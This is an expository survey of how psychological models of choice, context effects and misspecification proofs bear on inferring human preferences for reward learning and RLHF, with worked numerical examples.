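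In the decoy case, by contrast, the penalty that D imposes on B cannot be part of B's worth, because a buyer who chooses B gets the same car whether or not D is on offer. Trueblood, Brown and Heathcote, in *The Multiattribute Linear Ballistic Accumulator Model of Context Effects in Multialternative Choice*, add that all three context effects also occur when people judge which of three rectangles is largest, where nobody stands to lose anything. They think loss aversion could be recast as a general aversion to disadvantages, which would make it a feature of how people compare options. A program that fitted one loss-aversion parameter to both the earlier case and the decoy case would have to treat it as part of what the person values in the earlier case, but as part of the decision process in the decoy case.

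### Races with exact formulas

Trueblood and colleagues built their own model on the linear ballistic accumulator. *The simplest complete model of choice response time* (Brown and Heathcote, 2008) had proposed this accumulator as a simpler alternative to the leading models of choice and response time. Each option has an accumulator that starts at a random level and rises in a straight line, and the first to reach the boundary determines the choice. The speeds vary at random between decisions but stay constant within each one. For example, an accumulator that starts at 0.5 and rises by 1.5 per unit of time reaches a boundary of 2 after 1 unit. Because the paths are straight, the probability of each choice and response time has an exact formula.

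The multiattribute version adds a rule that sets each option's average speed to a constant plus its weighted advantages and disadvantages against every other option. The weight on a difference of size x is exp(−λx), so small differences get almost full weight and larger ones get less. Trueblood and colleagues justify this with evidence that people look longer at things that are hard to tell apart. They allow λ to differ between advantages and disadvantages, and the model produces the similarity effect only if the weight falls faster for disadvantages.

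With the original scores and λ at 0.2 for advantages and 0.4 for disadvantages, the decoy again favors A. Both A and B are better than D by 1 point in total. A has two advantages of 0.5 over D, which add up to 0.90 after weighting. B has an advantage of 2.5 and a disadvantage of 1.5, which leave a net advantage of 0.69 after weighting. A's accumulator is therefore faster on average by 0.21. A and B gain equally from the comparison with each other, so the decoy causes the whole gap.

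The λ parameters describe the deliberation process, and Trueblood and colleagues state that the resulting weights do not represent the importance of the attributes. Another parameter, m, curves the scale on which people perceive the scores. When m is above 1, people favor balanced options such as (2, 2) over lopsided ones such as (3, 1). Some people may actually want balance, in which case m is part of their values. But the model also uses m to explain the compromise effect, so a program that treated m as part of a person's values could include some of that context effect in the reward it infers.

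In this form, the model also lacks attribute weights, the parameters a reward learner most needs to estimate. It treats (3, 1) and (1, 3) as equally good for everyone, so it cannot represent a person who cares more about quality than economy. Adding a weight for each attribute would allow this, but different combinations of the weights, λ and m could then explain the same choices.

### One comparison at a time

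Other models build preferences from a sequence of small comparisons. *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* (Liu and Trueblood) classifies Noguchi and Stewart's multialternative decision by sampling (2018) as one of these models, because its preferences accumulate through relative comparisons between pairs of options. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* (Trueblood, Liu and colleagues) proposes a general framework in which a person usually compares two options on one attribute at a time. Preference for the better option rises by the difference between them, and preference for the other falls by the same amount. Attention determines how long each comparison lasts.

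With the original three cars, whether A or B comes out ahead depends on how the person divides attention among the pairs. If the person spends equal time on quality and economy, comparing A with B favors neither on average. A gains an average of 0.5 per unit of time spent comparing it with D, and so does B. If the person spends equal time on all three pairs, A and B tie. If the person spends half the time on A and D, because they look alike, and a quarter on each of the other pairs, A gains 0.25 per unit of time overall and B gains 0.125. If the person spends half the time on B and D instead, B is ahead by the same margin.

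In simulations by Trueblood, Liu and colleagues, more time spent comparing similar pairs of options produces all three context effects, and more time on dissimilar pairs reverses the attraction and compromise effects. Their model can also explain why rearranging the options on the screen changes or reverses these effects in some experiments. Correcting for a decoy therefore requires knowing how people divided their attention. A program that always corrected as if the decoy had helped the similar option would make its estimate of people's preferences worse whenever the layout led them to compare dissimilar options.

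In these models, the attribute scores and the importance of each attribute would count as values, and the choice of which pair to compare as process. Liu and Trueblood provide some support for this division. Their participants chose between counting jobs that differed in length and difficulty, then had to do some of the jobs they chose. Context effects persisted after this experience, but in the reverse of the usual direction. Liu and Trueblood suggest that participants learned how much each attribute mattered to them, and a model with unequal attribute weights reproduced the choices well. If they are right, people can have stable weights and still be swayed by comparisons.

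### Recovering values from the parameters

To separate values from process, a reward-learning program has to estimate both. Decision field theory has exact formulas for choices when an experimenter sets the decision time. Trueblood and colleagues report that fitting the theory to choices among several options takes heavy simulation when people choose when to stop, as annotators normally do. The leaky competing accumulator needs simulation in both cases because its activations cannot go below zero. Researchers had therefore judged both models almost entirely by whether they could reproduce the direction of the three effects. The linear ballistic accumulator avoids heavy simulation, and Trueblood, Liu and colleagues derive an approximation that makes their framework practical to fit to choices and response times.

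Estimates that are fast to compute can still be wrong. Researchers can check them through parameter recovery, which means simulating choices from known parameters, fitting the model to those choices and seeing whether they get the same parameters back. Reproducing the three effects is an easier test. Roe and colleagues varied inhibition and noise over a grid of 22 levels each and found all three effects across large regions of it. The explanation therefore doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers, but researchers can infer little about a person's inhibition or noise from seeing all three effects in that person's choices.

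Recovery can fail in the comparison model because people who value the options differently can have the same average preferences. Suppose one person weights both attributes at 0.5 and spends half the time on the pair A and D. A then gains 0.25 per unit of time and B gains 0.125. A second person who gives all pairs equal time, but has weights of about 0.66 on quality and 0.59 on economy, produces the same averages. The first person values A and B equally, while the second prefers A. To distinguish them from choices in this set, an estimate would have to rely on the fluctuations, where errors in the noise model matter most. A direct choice between A and B separates them easily, because only the second person will favor A. Varied sets of options may therefore improve recovery more than extra choices from the same set.

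Models with more parameters need more such variety. The version of decision field theory that Trueblood and colleagues describe has four free parameters when fitted to choices, which are the attention weight and three parameters that set how similarity turns into inhibition. Researchers often fix the noise and the boundary. Some parameter settings make preferences grow without limit, and Hotaling and colleagues defended the theory by letting the amount of noise differ between the three effects. Trueblood and colleagues doubt this defense because later experiments found all three effects with the same kind of materials.

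Pooling data from many people creates another ambiguity. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, cite earlier work showing that apparent context effects can arise when groups with strong but different attribute preferences are combined, even if no group shows the effect on its own. A process model fitted to the pooled choices would attribute differences in people's values to shifting attention. The opposite mistake is also possible, because one person whose attention moves between quality and economy can produce the same choice shares as a population divided between the two. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated choices by the same people, which RLHF datasets that pool single judgments do not provide.

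All these models also start from a table that scores each option on each attribute. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes the table, usually with two attributes. An annotator who compares two essays has no such table, so a program that infers the annotator's preferences would have to infer the attributes as well as their weights, the attention they receive and the inhibition between the essays.

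## What proofs show about inferring rewards from imperfect choices

A program that uses a model of deliberation has to infer both how a person decides and what the person values. Choices depend on both, so a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other. Researchers have proved several results about how inaccurate the inferred reward can be as a result. The most discouraging ones concern worst cases, so their practical importance depends on how realistic those cases are.

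### Opposite values, identical behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward and a planner. The reward R assigns a value to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward into a policy, which states what the person does in each situation. A program has to infer both R and p from the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program has the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would not help.

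Suppose a person always chooses tea over coffee. They may value tea at 1 and coffee at 0 and pick the drink with the higher reward, or they may value tea at −1 and coffee at 0 and pick the drink with the lower reward. Both explanations predict the same choices, because maximizing a reward function R is equivalent to minimizing −R.

The same construction works for people who make mistakes. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner that flips the sign of the reward and then does whatever p would do. Given −R, the reversed planner flips it back to R and so produces the same policy as p does given R, mistakes included. In the noisy-rational model, this means replacing β with −β and every reward r with −r, which leaves exp(β·r) unchanged. Response times would not distinguish the two either, because in the drift-diffusion model, a drift toward the better option under one set of values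 is the same drift, at the same rate, toward the worse option under the opposite values.

A program that doesn't know which account is right cannot guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the program does, its regret under some possible reward is at least half the worst regret possible. If one drink is worth 1 to the person and the other −1, but the program doesn't know which is which, always serving tea risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1, and no other rule guarantees less.

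When two theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. By this measure, the reversed pair is hardly more complex than the original, because it only adds two minus signs.

Simplicity also favors accounts in which the person has no preferences. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy, so no pair of planner and reward that fits can be much simpler than the policy. One pair that fits has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. This pair is barely more complex than the policy, so it is about as simple as any pair that fits.

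A realistic account is probably longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this part of the argument but don't prove it. They also have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest description.

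Standard models of choice rule out the reversed planner by assuming that people tend to choose what they value. Observation alone cannot justify this assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. Milder ambiguities are harder to remove. For example, assuming that people tend to choose what they value does not settle whether annotators who pick longer answers value length or are biased toward it.

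### How wrong the model can be

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that psychology can make models of behavior more accurate but will never remove all misspecification, the mismatch between the assumed model and actual behavior. Reward inference therefore has to work with a model that is only mostly accurate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which departures from a model leave the inferred reward usable. Their proofs assume unlimited data and a program that finds a reward under which its model reproduces the observed behavior.

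If the program assumes that people choose perfectly, even a small departure from perfect choice can make it infer the wrong preferences. For example, if someone takes tea nine times out of ten, the program must infer that they value tea and coffee equally, because otherwise they would never take coffee.

The noisy-rational model tolerates a wider range of human errors. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the goal is only to find the best policy, the model succeeds when people take every action with nonzero probability and take the best one most often in every situation. The program infers an action's value from the logarithm of its probability, so the most frequent action gets the highest value. Within those limits, people's errors can follow any pattern.

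This condition is weak, but context effects can violate it. If car B were slightly better than car A, the decoy in Roe and colleagues' example would probably still lead most buyers to choose A, and the program would wrongly infer that A is the best car.

Many uses of a reward model also require it to rank imperfect policies. This requires people to follow the noisy-rational formula exactly, although the program may have the wrong β. A wrong β multiplies every inferred value by the same number and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β could do harm, but their programs learned from limited feedback, while this proof assumes unlimited data.

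The true β must also be the same in every situation. Suppose the better of two medical answers is worth 2 more than the other, but annotators find the difference hard to judge and choose with a β of 0.5. The better of two limericks is worth only 1 more, but the difference is obvious and β is 2. Annotators choose the better medical answer 73% of the time and the better limerick 88% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1 for the medical answers and 2 for the limericks, so it puts a higher value on improving the limerick than on improving the medical answer.

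Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of such errors. Their scale compares how two rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. A distance of about 0.5 means the rewards are nearly unrelated. They prove that a program with the wrong discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, cannot guarantee that the reward it infers is closer than 0.5 to the true one, however small the mistake.

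Suppose a traveler can go straight to a town or stop at a village on the way. The direct trip is worth 1, and both legs of the detour are worth 0. The traveler's discount factor is 0.9, but the program assumes 0.95. Under that assumption, a reward of 95 for the first leg and −100 for the second fits the traveler's behavior as well as the true rewards do, because the detour is still worth 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. With the traveler's actual discount factor, this reward makes the detour worth 95 − 0.9 × 100 = 5, more than the direct trip.

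The example depends on large rewards that nearly cancel. With a gap of 0.05 between the discount factors, the second leg must carry a penalty of more than 20 to change the best route. A program that favored modest rewards would avoid the problem here. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards may prevent some of these failures, but the true reward must then be among those allowed.

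False beliefs about consequences are harder to dismiss because they can make different preferences lead to the same choices even when rewards are modest. Suppose someone thinks a path leads to a beach or a bog with equal probability, when it really leads to the beach 90% of the time. The path seems worth 0 to them whether they value the beach at 1 and the bog at −1 or the reverse. But its real value is 0.8 in the first case and −0.8 in the second. Even a program that accounted for the false belief would need data on other choices, such as one between the beach and the bog, to infer which place the person prefers.

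Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for any model in which behavior changes continuously with reward. In these models, two rewards with opposite rankings can produce almost identical behavior. With β = 1, people choose A 50.25% of the time if it is worth 0.01 more than B, and 49.75% if it is worth 0.01 less. A tiny error about behavior can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because adding 100 to the value of both options leaves the choice rates unchanged.

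When two options really are almost equal, choosing the worse one makes almost no difference. So this reversal is serious only if choice rates near 50% can have another cause, such as annotators overlooking a large difference.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average, over the person's actual choices, of the logarithm of the ratio of each choice's real probability to its modeled probability. They measured the error in reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

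The discouraging theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small D, yet whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even when the recorded actions are the ones that person was most likely to take under their true reward.

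In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest when it equals a hidden target. The program observes the person pick 1 and infers that the target is near 1. But this person has a bias that makes them vastly more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 1 when the target is near 0. The interval is so narrow that the bias hardly changes their overall behavior, but the program's only observation falls inside it. The researchers consider this kind of case unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

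The encouraging theorem requires strong log-concavity. If one plots the log-probability of any choice against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. It then has at most one peak. Under this condition,

average squared error in reward ≤ 2D / c

With unlimited data, the reason is fairly simple. At the true reward, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is exactly D below a perfect fit. The inferred reward fits best, but no better than a perfect fit, so its average log-likelihood is at most D higher than the true reward's. The inferred reward is at the curve's peak, and the curve bends enough that a point at distance d from the peak lies at least c·d²/2 below it. So if d is the distance between the true and inferred rewards, c·d²/2 is at most D.

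In the earlier example of two equally good answers, people chose the longer one 73% of the time, which led a Bradley–Terry model to infer a reward difference of 1 instead of 0. At the true reward, the model predicts a rate of 50%, and the divergence between the two rates is 0.11. If the difference in reward cannot exceed 2 in either direction, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error to 1.45. With a weaker bias, where people chose the longer answer only 55% of the time, the error would be 0.2 and the limit 0.31.

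Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Going up is therefore consistent with either a low or a high value of the parameter, so the curve has two peaks. A slight error in the model could make the wrong peak higher. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

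Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined and assume that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false. This assumption excludes the traveler's problem, where two rewards fit perfectly. Skalse and Abate also reject squared distance as a measure of error, because rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but lead to opposite actions. The two groups' conclusions are compatible. Small errors in the model can be harmless when the data single out one reward and the important differences in reward are large, but they are not guaranteed to be harmless in general.

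Hong and colleagues' experiments support the encouraging conclusion. Simulated people moved through grids with a goal worth 3, a closer waypoint worth 1 and lava that trapped them. Each move had a 30% chance of going the wrong way. Some underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The program inferred the goal's value by assuming that people were noisily rational and had neither bias. Its error grew with D and was small when D was small.

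The researchers found the same pattern in a game called Lunar Lander, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad from how someone flew. Ten people played the game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-optimal flying made larger errors about the pad's position than programs whose models were closer to the human policy.

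This is evidence that better models can improve inferred rewards, but the test conditions favored that result. The program had to infer only one number, and the researchers improved its model by mixing in the policy that had produced the data. A real process model might correct one bias but leave another. If the two biases had been canceling each other out, the inferred reward could get worse even though the model had become more realistic.

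### Uneven attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, considers annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. For each pair, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

η + β·Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the annotator would see after full consideration. The multiplier β is the attention they give to that difference, and unlike the usual rationality parameter, it can vary from pair to pair. The default η is a tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as its position or format. A choice rate near 50% can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that annotators rarely notice. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

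Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. Attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%, so a majority picks the better answer in every pair. But if the three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, with scores of about 1.11 for B, about 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

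In this example, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C. Score differences add, so a single set of scores would require 2.4 for A over C, but the actual figure is 0.4. The fit is a compromise that lowers A's score and raises B's. Decision field theory can produce a similar pattern, since it also makes some comparisons more reliable than others.

Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, so even a more flexible model could not recover the right scores from them. Without defaults, choice rates fix only the product of attention and reward difference, as with β in the noisy-rational model. With defaults, they do not even fix the sign of that difference. If people choose A 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. A reward difference of 1 with attention of 1 and no default fits, but so does a difference of −1 with attention of 1 and a default of 2.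 Defaults can be adjusted this way for every pair at once, so any set of rewards can fit any set of choice rates. The three quantities are therefore not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not reveal them.

If we assume that there are no defaults, the majority choice in each pair shows which answer is better, but not by how much. In the three-answer example, this gives the correct order. But RLHF datasets rarely contain repeated judgments of the same pair, so finding the majority choices would require new data.

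When annotators pay less attention, the program also needs more of their judgments. Suppose there is no default and the program knows β. If two answers' rewards differ by 1, determining which is better with a 5% risk of error takes at least 4 judgments when β is 1 and at least 325 when β is 0.1. Getting annotators to look more carefully may therefore help more than hiring more of them.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairings of 32 models. Giving each model a single score could not explain about 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. In simulations where such scores fully determined the odds, chance produced an average of 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached the observed figure.

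The effect was small, and a single score per model still predicted the votes almost as well as a separate win rate for each pair. When ties counted as half a win for each side, the excess fell just short of conventional significance. Xing notes that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern. The votes are therefore consistent with uneven attention but do not show that it caused the pattern.

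Tavares and colleagues' perceptual data, where the right answer is known, give stronger evidence that people differ. Twenty-five participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. In Xing's analysis, a given difference between the bars changed the log-odds of choice six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. This could reflect eyesight or effort as much as attention, but a reward learner that assumed one β for everyone would be wrong whatever the cause.

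### What psychology can contribute

A process model can help by ruling out some of the explanations that choices leave open. Xing's result allows attention and defaults to take any value for each pair of options. Decision field theory instead ties the reliability of a choice to how similar the options are, so far fewer explanations fit the choices. Whether those include the true reward depends on whether the theory is right, which a good fit to choices cannot establish.

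Defenders of process models can reply that psychology has evidence beyond the observed choices. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves observe that people routinely infer one another's preferences and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about how others think, and psychologists can state those assumptions and test parts of them. They can also measure errors directly in tasks where the correct choice is known, such as perceptual tasks.

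Experiments can also isolate some defaults. Suppose people choose answer A 82% of the time when it is on the left and 62% when it is on the right. The log-odds are about 1.5 and 0.5. If position has no bearing on quality, it must add 0.5 on the left and subtract 0.5 on the right, so the rest of the preference for A is worth 1. This inference requires both the data from the second arrangement and the normative assumption that position is irrelevant, which hardly anyone would dispute.

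The same method does not work for length, because swapping the positions leaves the longer answer just as long. Researchers could add words to an answer and see whether people choose it more often, but they would still have to decide whether the extra words made the answer better. Response times add information about how strong a preference is, but they would not settle this question either, because a bias toward length could speed up a decision just as a real preference would.

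Estimates from the laboratory may also not apply to other judgments. A person's sensitivity to the angle of a bar is a poor guide to how well they notice a flaw in a proof. The difference between chocolate and wine suggests that biases vary with the material too, so a program would need evidence about the kind of judgment it is learning from.

People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A program that treated the standard theory as correct would classify some people's considered preferences as errors. If it instead took every choice at face value, it would preserve errors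 that some people would have corrected.

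## Laboratory experiments on context effects

Psychologists built the multi-option models largely to explain context effects, so the case for using those models in reward learning depends on how reliable the effects are. A program that ignores reliable effects will misinterpret choices from lists, but always correcting for the effects will introduce errors if they appear only with some materials.

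### Measuring the effects

Some experimenters compare choices between A and B with choices among A, B and a third option. Others always show three options and vary whether the third is on A's side or B's. When it is on A's side, people should choose A more often in tests of attraction and compromise, and less often in tests of similarity.

*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood et al., 2013) explains why such shifts rule out every model that gives each option a fixed strength, including the noisy-rational model. Suppose A's share rises and B's falls when the experimenter replaces a decoy near B with a decoy near A. If strengths were fixed, A's gain would imply that the new decoy is a weaker competitor than the old one, but B's loss would imply that it is stronger, so no fixed strengths can produce both changes.

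Tversky demonstrated the similarity effect in 1972 with very few participants. By Trueblood and colleagues' count, all eight showed it when choosing among gambles and six of eight when choosing among candidates, but only three of eight did in a perceptual task. In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto demonstrated the attraction effect with beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera film and televisions, describing each option with two numbers, such as a beer's price and quality rating. For a car with 3 points for quality and 1 for economy, the most effective decoy has the same quality but even worse economy, such as (3, 0.5). A decoy with lower quality and the same economy, such as (2.5, 1), has little effect. Simonson demonstrated the compromise effect in 1989 with similar materials, including calculator batteries that differed in expected life and risk of corrosion.

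*Rigorously Testing Multialternative Decision Field Theory Against Random Utility Models* (Berkowitsch, Scheibehenne and Rieskamp, 2014) gives the clearest choice shares for all three effects in the same people. In the second of its two studies, 48 students first filled in a missing value, such as the price of a lighter racing bike, to make two products equally attractive. A few days later, they chose among those two products and a third that the researchers had designed to favor one of the original two.

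| Effect | Product the third option should help | Its rival | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 61% | 36% | 3% |
| Compromise | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Similarity | 38% | 33% | 28% |

Without context effects, people should have chosen the two matched products equally often. The researchers designed half of the sets to favor one product of each pair and half to favor the other, so an error in the matching would not produce this pattern. A program that assumed IIA and was given only sets favoring the same product would infer a reward difference of about 0.5 from the attraction sets, 0.4 from the compromise sets and 0.1 from the similarity sets. The similarity effect was uncertain, partly because rounding had spoiled half of the sets meant to test it.

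People also differed in which effects they showed. Only nine of the 48 participants leaned in the expected direction on all three. Those with a stronger attraction effect tended to show a stronger compromise effect (a correlation of 0.49) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.53). A correction fitted to the average person would therefore move some people's inferred rewards in the wrong direction.

Trueblood and colleagues found the effects in a task that has nothing to do with preferences. On each of 720 trials, students picked the rectangle with the largest area from a set of three black rectangles. On the trials that tested for attraction, two of the rectangles were equally large and the third, the decoy, was a slightly smaller version of one of them. With the more effective kind of decoy, people chose the rectangle it resembled 51% of the time and the equally large one 45% of the time. When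 the decoy resembled the other large rectangle instead, they chose that one 56% of the time and the first 41% of the time. Separate groups took part in the tests of similarity and compromise. The similarity effect appeared in 69% of participants and the compromise effect in 66%, although the latter just missed conventional significance.

Since the two rectangles had the same area, the shift was an error and not a change in what people wanted. This result supports the view that a reward learner should discard context effects rather than treat them as part of a person's values.

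### Realistic options

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) point out in *The Limits of Attraction* that nearly all demonstrations of the attraction effect gave a number for every attribute. Shoppers rarely see such numbers and instead look at the picture on a television or taste a drink. The researchers ran 19 comparisons with options people could see or taste, including fruit, jelly beans, photographs of hotel rooms and cups of Kool-Aid, and none showed a significant attraction effect. Adding a diluted grape Kool-Aid to the normal grape and cherry reduced the share of people who chose normal grape from 53% to 39%. The paper calls such a drop a repulsion effect, though this one was just short of significant.

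They counted an effect as attraction only if the decoy raised the target's share of all choices. A reward learner's inferences depend instead on the odds of choosing the target over its rival, which can rise even if the decoy takes a few choices from both. But by the published percentages, those odds rose in only seven of the 19 comparisons and fell in 12, so the decoys did not consistently favor the target by this measure either.

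Some of the decoys were also unsuitable, because a decoy has to seem worse than the target to everyone, and some people like jalapeño popcorn or ginger mints. The only significant repulsion effect came from a bottled water called Duck Fart, a name that may have made spring water in general less appealing.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the options stayed the same and only their presentation changed. In one, participants chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. The decoy was a 23% chance of $507. With the probabilities printed as numbers, the decoy raised the riskier gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28%. With the probabilities shown as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. In units of reward, the decoy shifted the inferred difference between the two original gambles by 0.87 with numbers and by 0.12 with wheels. A second pair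 of gambles gave similar results.

Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five tests with purely numerical options, in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute or read a description of it. Those 27 include failed attempts to replicate well-known results. Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had reported in 2004 that 43% of business students chose a combined print and web subscription, rising to 72% when the list also offered print alone at the same price. When Frederick and colleagues gave the same choice to 256 picnickers in Boston, 26% chose the combined subscription without the print-only option and 23% chose it with that option. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect with rectangles.

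Yang and Lynn (2014) made 91 attempts to produce an attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable effects. This was more than would be likely by chance, but significantly fewer than they expected given the statistical power of their studies. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* later reviewed the evidence and concluded that the effect is fairly robust when options are described with numbers, typically weaker with pictures, and sometimes reversed.

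Rearranging options on the screen can change or reverse context effects. In one of Frederick and colleagues' tests, a survey of about 4,000 web users, the numerical options were in a column and the pictures were in a row, so the layout could have caused part of the difference between numbers and pictures. Berkowitsch and colleagues also cite several experiments in which context effects varied with how long people deliberated.

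Comparing two essays is more like tasting drinks than reading a table of ratings. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect a strong attraction effect among annotators, although no experiment used long written answers. Showing numerical scores for accuracy and style next to each answer would be closer to the conditions in which the effect occurs reliably.

### Process models against logit and probit

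Turner, Schley and colleagues, in *Competing theories of multialternative, multiattribute preferential choice*, observe that researchers rarely put models of this kind through rigorous quantitative tests. Berkowitsch and colleagues ran such a test of decision field theory, comparing it with the logit model (the noisy-rational formula) and the probit model, which assumes normally distributed errors instead. To make the theory easier to fit, they assumed that people deliberate until their preferences settle. This assumption yields exact formulas for the choice probabilities, but the resulting model cannot predict response times.

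In their first study, 30 students chose among digital cameras with five attributes. The researchers had removed every set in which one camera was at least as good as another in all respects, so no attraction effect could arise. Decision field theory fitted 22 students best, but it had seven free parameters and its rivals had five each. After a penalty for the extra parameters, the logit model fitted 25 students best and decision field theory fitted only one best.

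The researchers then selected 72 new sets on which the models disagreed most and tested the predictions on another 30 students. They scored each model by how little probability it gave to the actual choices, so lower scores are better. The probit model scored 6.5, decision field theory 6.8, random guessing 9.8 and the logit model 12.0. The logit model identified the most popular camera in 75% of the sets, but it was far too confident when it was wrong. A rationality parameter β set too high would produce this overconfidence, so re-estimating it for the new group might have corrected much of the logit model's poor score. Since the probit model did at least as well as decision field theory without describing deliberation, decision field theory's lead over the logit model is not evidence that its account of deliberation is right.

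The study with the matched products was a more favorable test of decision field theory, because the researchers had designed every set to produce a context effect. They fitted each model to most of a student's choices and used it to predict the six they had held back. The geometric mean of the probabilities that decision field theory gave to the chosen products was about 42%, compared with 38% for logit, 37% for probit and 33% for guessing. The theory made the best predictions for about two thirds of the students. The held-back sets were of the same three kinds as the rest, so this result doesn't show that the theory would predict choices from ordinary lists better than the other models.

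For reward learning, the estimated attribute weights matter more than the predictions. With the cameras, the weights from decision field theory and from the logit model had an average correlation of 0.94, so the choice of model would have made almost no difference to the researchers' conclusions about people's values. In the study with context effects, the correlations fell to between 0.21 and 0.39. Much of this disagreement may be estimation error rather than a sign that the theory had removed a bias from the weights, because the logit and probit weights had correlations of only 0.19 to 0.34 in that study, and neither of those models corrects for context. Berkowitsch and colleagues did not test which weights were closest to what the students valued, although the matching task had given them an independent measure.

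Hancock, Hess and Choudhury, who ran their own comparisons, described this work as the only previous test of decision field theory against mainstream choice models. Researchers have more often compared process models with one another, mostly using choices alone and with inconclusive results. *Response-time data provide critical constraints on dynamic models of multi-alternative, multi-attribute choice* (2019) therefore compared four such models using both choices and response times from 12 experiments. Choices from lists may contain too little information to distinguish one account of deliberation from another.

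### Lists and pairs in RLHF

The usual RLHF query shows only two answers, so it cannot include a decoy. Some queries offer more, for example when an employee helping a customer picks one of several replies suggested by a language model. Xu and colleagues prove under what conditions such lists make a reward model score the wrong kind of message higher, as in their example where a 60% majority splits its votes between two interchangeable messages.

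Suppose a language model writes lists of n messages and each message is of the popular kind with probability ζ. In lists that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up on average this fraction of the messages:

F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ)

A reward model that assumes IIA predicts that people will choose equally good messages equally often. If they choose the popular kind less often than it appears on the lists, the reward model gives it a lower score than the unpopular kind. With enough data, the final language model then produces the unpopular kind almost every time. This happens whenever the proportion of people who prefer the popular kind is below F.

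In pairs with one message of each kind, F is always one half, so any majority wins. In lists of four with ζ = 0.8, F is 0.66, and a 60% majority loses. A majority becomes more likely to lose as the language model gets better at writing messages that most people like, because those messages then compete with one another more often.

The same failure affects direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers might convert each choice from a list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this could have its own flaws. The most obvious conversion, which counts the chosen message as beating every other message on the list, fails in their example. Given 100 lists with two popular messages and one of the other kind, people choose the less popular kind 40 times. Each of those choices counts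 as two wins over popular messages. In the other 60 lists, people choose a popular message, which counts as one win over the less popular kind. The less popular kind therefore still comes out ahead, by 80 wins to 60. Asking annotators to rank the whole list would solve the problem here, since 60% of them would rank both popular messages above the other one.

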